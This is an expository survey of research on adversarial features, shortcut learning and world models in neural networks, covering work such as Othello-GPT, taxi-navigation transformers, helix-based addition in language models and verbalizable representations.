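Unlike cats with elephant skin, adversarial examples look normal to people, yet they cause networks to make errors. Many researchers took these errors for a defect in the networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that an alteration that makes a classifier change its label from "dog" to "cat" often adds a real sign of a cat that people can't see.

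They define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

An invented example shows how a feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with random variation of 10% of the brightness range. In one class, a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs shifts every number by 0.5% of the range. In the other class, the shift is reversed. Nobody could see this shift, but adding up the numbers with the pattern's signs gives a signal of 15.4 against noise of 5.5, which identifies the class 99.7% of the time. An adversary can reverse the signal by shifting every number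 by 1% of the range against its class's pattern. The average of y·f(x) then falls from 0.94 to −0.94, although the picture looks the same.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They picked a new class for each training image in CIFAR-10, altered the image slightly until a standard classifier gave that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the altered images look like dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

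In a harder version, the new class depended on the old one. For example, all pictures of dogs were labeled as cats. A network that learned the visible content of those pictures would have called ordinary dogs cats. The network trained on them still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have relied heavily on the invisible changes.

In a second experiment, the researchers started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a given training image. The adjusted pictures kept mainly the features that the robust network used. A classifier trained on them in the ordinary way was considerably resistant to adversarial examples, so vulnerability to such examples comes at least partly from the training data.

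### Bugs as well as features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples come from quirks of a single classifier. He constructed examples that fool a network but don't help a new network trained on them classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they never claimed that useful invisible features are the only cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the distinction and calls the examples that come from quirks *adversarial bugs*.

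*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes two kinds of feature that fit the definition. In the first, many weak signals add up to one strong but fragile feature, as in the invented example. The second is a robust signal mixed with meaningless noise. If an adversary can change the noise enough to outweigh the signal, the mixture is useful and fragile, although everything useful in it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues reply that such mixtures could not explain their result, because a new network would learn nothing about real cats from the changed noise and so would fail on ordinary photographs.

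Some evidence suggests that people can partly see what networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did much better than chance on most of the images. However, guessing a machine's answer from a short list is much easier than recognising the object oneself, and the results offer little evidence about changes that are too small to see.

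Developers can discourage fragile features by *adversarial training*, which minimises the error on the worst permitted version of each image. *Ignition Phase* (2025), citing Tsipras and colleagues, notes that this usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. If the invisible patterns are predictive, a network that has to ignore them has less information to use. Long training can also make a network somewhat robust without this method, as it did for the networks with region migration.

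Feature visualisation by plain optimisation produces fine-grained noise that resembles adversarial changes, so researchers add constraints that suppress the noise and make the picture recognisable. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this can hide patterns the network uses. The conflict between making a picture recognisable and showing what the network uses is much smaller in adversarially trained networks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom and colleagues reported that optimisation on such networks gives recognisable images without the usual constraints.

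### Shortcuts

The cow classifier's use of grass is an example of *shortcut learning*, in which a network learns a rule that works on its training data and on test data from the same source but fails elsewhere. Unlike an invisible pattern, grass is obvious to people, but they know that it doesn't make an animal a cow.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other, so a network could do well by identifying which system an X-ray came from. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Ranking X-rays by hospital system alone gave 0.86. The network reached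 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

A drop at a new hospital could have other causes, such as different equipment or different patients, so the researchers looked for the shortcut directly. A network trained to name the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time, so the hospital could be identified from the X-rays. The researchers then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals in the training data. A large difference improved results on X-rays from those hospitals but not on X-rays from the third. This test comes closer to showing that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because it changed only how useful the shortcut was.

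No test on data from the original hospitals would have revealed the problem. Visualising units might have helped, but only if someone had questioned whether a marker in the corner of an X-ray was a medical sign.

### What a large vision model represents

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from labelled photographs. DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, learned from photographs without labels, and developers use it as a starting point for many tasks. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al., 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 directions on DINOv2 and examined which directions different tasks use.

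Some of the entries were familiar, such as those for boundaries, which mattered most for segmentation (dividing a picture into objects). Estimating distance used three families of entries that correspond to the depth cues available to a single eye. Classification relied on less expected entries, which are active everywhere in a picture except on the object. People can understand such an "elsewhere" entry once they see it, but few would list it among the things they notice in a photograph of a rabbit. A collection of concepts labeled by people, like the one in *Network Dissection*, would probably have no name for it.

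Fel and colleagues also question whether concepts are best described as directions. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors, so the output of one attention head must lie inside the shape whose corners are those vectors. The model then adds the outputs of several heads. One head might place a token near "rabbit" among the animals, another near "brown" among the colours, and a third near "fluffy" among the textures. The possible sums form another flat-sided shape, called a Minkowski sum. On this account, a concept is a region near a landmark point, and a token moved far enough in the "rabbit" direction would leave the "rabbit" region. The evidence is preliminary, and much of it comes from a dictionary method whose entries can vary between training runs.

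### Which things belong together

People and networks can give a picture the same name and still disagree about what it resembles. Researchers test this with odd-one-out questions, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least. For a network, they take the dot product of the activation vectors for each pair of pictures and count the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

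Suppose a network uses two numbers to represent a thing, one for how animal-like it is and one for how spotted. A leopard is (1, 3), a house cat is (1, 0) and a leopard-print sofa is (0, 3). The leopard and the sofa have a dot product of 9, and the leopard and the cat only 1, so the cat is the odd one out. Most people would pick the sofa. Multiplying the second number by 0.1 changes the products to 0.09 and 1, so the same information, with less weight on spots, now gives the sofa too.

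Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. The training data and objective greatly affected how well a network agreed with people, while its size and architecture hardly mattered. A linear transformation fitted to people's answers on one set of pictures substantially improved agreement on others. This fits the earlier point that a network's outputs don't determine the geometry of its last layer, so disagreement about raw distances is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. The networks represented food and animals well, but they did seem to lack some concepts, such as whether an object has to do with sport or royalty.

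In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used human judgements to change the networks. They trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices, then trained existing vision models to match the teacher's similarities between pictures. The adjusted models agreed better with people on several kinds of similarity question and performed better on unfamiliar pictures. The improvement on unfamiliar pictures is the more important result because the training did not directly target it, whereas better agreement with people was expected.

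### What more data and larger models have changed

The preference for texture has shrunk the most. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their largest model chose the shape in 87% of the cue-conflict images, close to the 96% for people. The model was also trained on billions of images, so its size alone may not explain the result. ResNet-50 reached 81% with no increase in size when it was trained on images whose texture didn't help identify the object.

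Language can also shift the balance. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures. The share of shape answers ranged from 49% to 72% depending only on how the question was worded. Both cues must have been available inside the model, and the wording influenced which one determined the answer. None of the models gave shape answers as often as people do.

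Mistakes have proved more stubborn. If a person and a network are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pictures. Researchers therefore measure how far the agreement exceeds this level:

consistency = (observed agreement − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)

The result is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two fail on exactly the same pictures. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat people on most kinds of distorted picture. But the models still failed on different pictures from people, while networks trained in quite different ways tended to fail on the same pictures as each other. Training on far more images often narrowed the gap between the models' errors and people's, but did not close it.

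More data helps with shortcuts only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the answer. The hospital would have remained just as useful a clue after adding a million more X-rays from the same two hospitals. Adding a few thousand from hospitals with different rates of pneumonia might have exposed the problem.

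## Whether language models detect the structure of the world or surface regularities

Language models learn almost entirely from text, which is full of shortcuts. One position is that a model can predict text well only if it represents what the text is about, such as the layout of a city or the state of a game. The other is that a model can predict text well by learning a huge number of local regularities, such as that "Christmas" follows "Merry". *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes this as a choice between "stochastic parrots", a phrase from Bender and colleagues, and emergent *world models*.

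Work on belief states supports the view that ideal predictors detect the structure of the world, but a real model only has to predict its training text well. The two positions imply different behavior on unusual inputs, where local regularities should fail. The clearest experiments therefore use small artificial worlds, in which researchers know the true state and can create situations that never occur in training.

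### A board reconstructed from moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves, and each move was a token for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The data did not indicate that the squares formed a grid or that the discs had colours.

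In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games that began with the fourth was 0.02%. The network could not have memorised these games as a whole, though games with different openings can reach the same board.

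The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong for more than 20% of squares in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer had an error of 1.7% in the network's best layer. The same kind of probe had an error of about 25% on an untrained network, so the probe alone could not account for the lower error.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this board by changing the activation vector until the probe decoded a different colour on one square. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A list of correlations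 between moves would be unlikely to cover boards that never occur, so this is strong evidence that the network applies the rules to a represented board.

### Why "mine" was readable and "black" was not

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the Othello board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the nonlinearity came from the choice of labels (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). Linear probes were at most 75% accurate when the pieces were labelled "black" and "white", but almost perfect when they were labelled "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours".

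The two sets of labels are related by exclusive-or:

| Player to move | Disc is "mine" | Disc is "yours" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | white |
| White | white | black |

A disc is black when either White moves next or the disc is "mine", but not both. If the network encodes each of these two conditions along a direction, the disc's colour can be computed from the activation vector, but not by an affine function. A probe trained only on Black's turns would succeed, because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing on those turns.

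This explanation also predicts an accuracy close to 75%. Averaged over a game, 47% of the squares are empty, and a linear probe can identify those. If it guesses the colour of the rest, its accuracy should be 0.47 + 0.53 · 0.5 = 73.5%.

The network may use "mine" and "yours" because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. A move is legal if it traps a line of "yours" between the new disc and one of "mine". In terms of black and white, the network would need two versions of this rule.

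A probe can therefore fail because the researcher looked for the wrong property. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. But someone who tries enough properties may find one that a probe can read by accident, and the control on an untrained network was weak because the probe's accuracy was at most 37%, less than it would get by always answering "empty". The edits are much more convincing. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square reduced the errors in the predicted moves from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

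Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network contains several mechanisms for predicting legal moves, in which case it uses both a model of the game and shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it had the whole board right. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions as expected.

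### Valid routes and impossible streets

A nearly perfect record of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice, so a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, would choose legally in more than 99% of positions.

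Vafa and colleagues proposed tests that look further ahead. If two routes lead to the same place, every continuation legal after one is legal after the other. Their *compression* score measures how closely a network's accepted continuations match after two such routes. A continuation counts as accepted if the network gives each step a probability above 1%. They applied the score to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start and destination, followed by compass directions.

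One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The last three columns of the table show how often each network completed a valid route when the researchers replaced some of its turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression | No detours | 10% of turns replaced | 75% replaced |
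|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their algorithm added a new street only when the real ones couldn't account for a route. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were evidently not just random.

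The Othello network trained on random games did well on the same tests, but another that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board. Random data gave better results in both Othello and navigation, probably because purposeful data covers fewer situations. A set of shortest routes, for example, contains no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

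### The map inside the taxi network

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They computed a direction for each intersection by subtracting the overall average activation vector from the average at that intersection. With these directions, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

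They then tested whether the network uses the positions. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. In 200 scenes, the network made the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they used random intersections instead, and never without an edit. The network also represents streets. After the researchers added an intersection's direction and entered a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets they tested.

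A separate circular representation encodes the bearing of the destination. Removing this representation left the taxi's moves legal but made the taxi much worse at reaching distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the impossible streets to superposition. The network represents about 4,500 intersections as directions that lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. The test routes were also much longer than the training routes, with a median distance from start to destination of 32 moves instead of 9. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens. The direction for another intersection can then become the most active, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so most of these mix-ups are harmless.

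A low compression score therefore need not mean that a model's map is faulty. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the activations encoded the correct shared position after both routes. Yet 94 of the pairs failed the compression test, mainly because the complete rides were long and unusual. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already used different test pairs so that trouble with long-range planning would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

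Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the share of routes that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The random-walk network's internal map therefore seems closer to the real street map than earlier concluded, although that conclusion still seems right that the network was unreliable. Since compression remained well below 1, a weak position signal may not be the only problem.

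The earlier conclusion holds up better for the network trained on shortest routes. The same method identified only 12.7% of the intersections reliably, and moving the represented position worked for only 14.9%. On ordinary routes, this network was as accurate as the one with the good map.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network can easily learn after its initial training. A network that has learned the laws of motion from planetary orbits should need few examples to learn to calculate forces. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

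They then trained it further to give the force on a planet, which Newton's law defines as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right formula every time.

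Predicting these orbits accurately may not require any law of force. The simulated planets do not affect each other, so each one retraces the same path, and after one lap a network could predict the next by copying. The formulas also exaggerate the failure. A planet much lighter than its sun follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The positions therefore contain almost no information about the planet's mass, which the network needed and the comparison model received. This missing information cannot explain the poor results within a single orbit, where the mass is constant.

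Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. A transformer trained on Othello did this 70.3% of the time, no better than an untrained one at 70.8%. Different boards were more likely to get the same label if they had the same legal moves. A network trained to output the board itself sometimes produced a board with wrong squares but the correct set of legal moves.

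This result may be compatible with the accurate probes and successful edits. The label for a random board depends on all 64 squares together, so such labels could be hard to learn even for a network that represents each square accurately. Grouping by legal moves is not strong evidence against a world model either, because the random-walk taxi network also groups intersections this way and has a detailed map.

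### Three accounts of addition

For addition, researchers have traced the mechanism in language models trained on ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three represent a number a by its position along a line and on four circles, which together form a generalised helix:

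a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. In 36 + 59, for example, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324° on the circle with a period of 10. The angles sum to 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with a period of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95.

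Adding the two vectors would not add their angles, because

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

Computing the helix for a sum from the helices for the two numbers requires multiplication, so the network needs a nonlinear step. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into logits.

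Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation vector with the helix's approximation of the right number's vector. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's full vector and 6.13 for an equally large set of its principal components. On other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, which suggests that GPT-J represents more about numbers than the helix captures.

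Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One added approximate values and got about 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and only 95 fits both results. Goodfire describes an addition module that similarly solves several smaller problems at once. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10.

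In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues instead attribute arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", in which individual units follow separate rules of thumb, such as favouring answers with a certain pattern of digits or in a certain range.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If s is the sum, two units that read its helix might compute

u₁ = max(0, cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9)

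u₂ = max(0, cos(2π(s − 95)/100) − 0.95)

The first unit is active only when the sum ends in 5. The second is active only for sums from 90 to 100 or, because the circle repeats, from 190 upwards. A researcher who examined these units separately would find two rules of thumb, and one who traced the computation would find a last-digit path and an approximate path. Both would be describing parts of one computation on the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that helices can also model the inputs to individual units in GPT-J, which supports this reading.

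Researchers still disagree about how uniform the method is. Rotation treats every sum alike, while a collection of separate rules may have gaps. The models' mistakes could help to decide between these explanations. An answer that is off by ten matches the correct one exactly on the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and is only 36° away on the largest circle. Imprecise rotation should therefore produce many answers that are off by ten, whereas missing rules should produce mistakes that cluster around particular sums.

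Both sides of the wider debate can cite addition as evidence, because the individual rules are local but together follow the structure of the number system. Vafa and colleagues cite other researchers who found a similar "bag of heuristics" in a network trained on Othello.

### The same picture from different networks

The taxi networks show that networks with similar performance can have very different internal structure. Kumar and colleagues, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), proposed that ordinary training often leaves this structure disorganised. Their examples come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones to develop further. Each picture is drawn by a small network that turns the coordinates of each pixel into a colour. The network receives no other inputs, so researchers can show everything a unit does as an image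 of its output at each pixel.

Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train new networks to reproduce pictures from the site, including a skull and a butterfly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports that the copy of the butterfly was nearly identical to the original, but the network that drew it had much less regular activations. That network's units produced asymmetric, finely detailed patterns that did not follow the parts of the butterfly. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. The bred networks have *unified factored* representations, in which units often correspond to recognisable parts.

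The difference could matter when, for example, a network draws a symmetric picture with two wings. If x is the signed horizontal distance from the centre, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network can compute |x| first and use it to draw both wings, so changing one later weight changes both. A network with separate units for the left and right wings can produce the same picture, but changing one of its weights may alter only one wing, and the network would have to learn any new wing pattern twice.

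*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) attributes the contrast to selection. Picbreeder's users favoured networks whose variations were interesting, while gradient descent only reduces error.

It is uncertain how far this extends to language models. Each of the new networks had to learn a single picture, and training covered every possible input, so a rule that also worked elsewhere gave no advantage. Language models constantly process new text, which favours rules that apply to many cases. The bred networks are also an unusual standard, since people picked them from a vast number of networks that mostly produced shapeless blobs. The number helix, which is used for thousands of sums, and the separate beliefs about five hidden processes are evidence that gradient descent can produce unified structure.

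### What a model can put into words

A language model may be able to report only some of its representations, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026). So if a model mixes general structure with rules of thumb, asking it which it used may not reveal the answer.

The researchers looked for these representations with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that it measures an activation's causal effect on the eventual output, averaged over many contexts. The effect of a direction v on a word is roughly

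average over contexts of (∂ logit of the word / ∂h) · v

A direction that tends to raise the logit for "spider" represents something about spiders that the model is ready to output, even if it is not about to write the word. The researchers call the set of such representations the *J-space*. They report that a model can describe the contents of its J-space, hold them on request and use them as intermediate steps in reasoning it does not write out. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places the J-space in a band of middle layers.

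The paper compares the J-space to the small part of the brain's activity that people can consciously access, while most processing runs automatically. If the comparison holds, a model's explanation of its answer could leave out patterns that determined the answer. For example, a model might rotate numbers on a helix without being able to report this.

Because the lens averages over contexts, a pattern that is absent from the J-space may still be one that the model can report in some contexts. If a model like Othello-GPT could also name the colour of a disc, its "mine" direction would raise the logit for "black" on Black's turns and lower it on White's. The average effect would be close to zero, even though the direction changed the logit on every turn.

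Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary after several exchanges with one of the paper's authors, while the paper was still changing. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which supports the method more than the broader claims.

### Tests of current models

Most experiments on world models used small networks or models that are now several years old. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats, but its compression score was only 0.21, meaning that it often accepted different further clues after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. The taxi results are a reason for caution about this score, because nobody has checked whether GPT-4's activations encoded the same arrangements in both cases.

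Newer tests still concentrate on behaviour. *World Agent* (2026) has a model run a simulated world, which includes working out how each event changes later ones. The eight models tested scored steadily lower as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predict the effects of interventions in worlds with many interacting agents. It also examines whether better predictions lead to better decisions.

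A model could score low on such a test because it has no adequate representation of the world, or because it has one but fails to track its current position in it, as the taxi network did. Distinguishing between these explanations requires access to the model's activations, which outside researchers do not have for most leading commercial models.
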